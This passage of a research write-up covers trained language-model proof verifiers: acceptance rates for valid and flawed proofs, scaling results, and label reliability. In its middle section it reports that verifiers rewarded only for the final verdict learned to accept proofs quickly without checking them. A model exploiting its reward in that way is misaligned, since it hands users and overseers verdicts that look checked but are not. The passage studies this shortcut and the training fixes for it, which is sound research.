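| Invented result | 27.8% | 41.3% | 55.6% |

These figures and the overall accuracy imply that the model accepted about 90% of valid proofs both before and after training. Its acceptance of flawed proofs fell from 56% to 43%. The ratio of the acceptance rate for valid proofs to that for flawed ones therefore rose only from 1.6 to 2.1, compared with 8.9 for T1 on problems with numerical answers. The test sets and models differ, but the gap shows that flawed proofs are much harder to reject than wrong numerical answers.

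Larger verifiers did better after training, which raised overall accuracy from 71.9% to 79.0% for a 14B model and from 72.5% to 82.4% for a 32B model. Before training, size made almost no difference. Yang and colleagues also tested best-of-N on 18 contest problems with 48 proofs per problem, and the trained 8B verifier chose better proofs than the untrained model did. They didn't have each generator judge its own proofs, so the test doesn't measure the scorer advantage directly.

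Part of the leniency comes from training. A verifier writes a long check but is rewarded only for the final verdict, so a correct guess can earn as much as a careful analysis. Early in training, the models tended to accept proofs in a few lines, while a rejection required a long search for the flaw. A common training method gives every response the same total weight, so a 100-token acceptance counts as much as a 900-token rejection, which strengthens the tendency to accept quickly. Giving every token the same weight gives the longer response 90% of the total, and the models became long-winded. Yang and colleagues mixed the two schemes, which in this example gives the short response 34% of the weight and the long one 66%. They also had another language model withhold the reward from garbled checks, even when the verdict was right.

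Reliable labels are also harder to obtain for proofs. Yang and colleagues collected five verdicts on each proof from three leading models and kept the proof only if all five agreed. People then checked samples from 30 groups of proofs, each with its own source, generator and prompting method. Only 18 groups passed, and in those the models and human graders agreed 94.3% of the time on average. In one group that failed, people agreed with the unanimous verdict on only 9 of the 18 proofs they compared. Some proofs therefore still need to be checked by hand, even if several strong models are asked for verdicts or the generator itself is asked several times.
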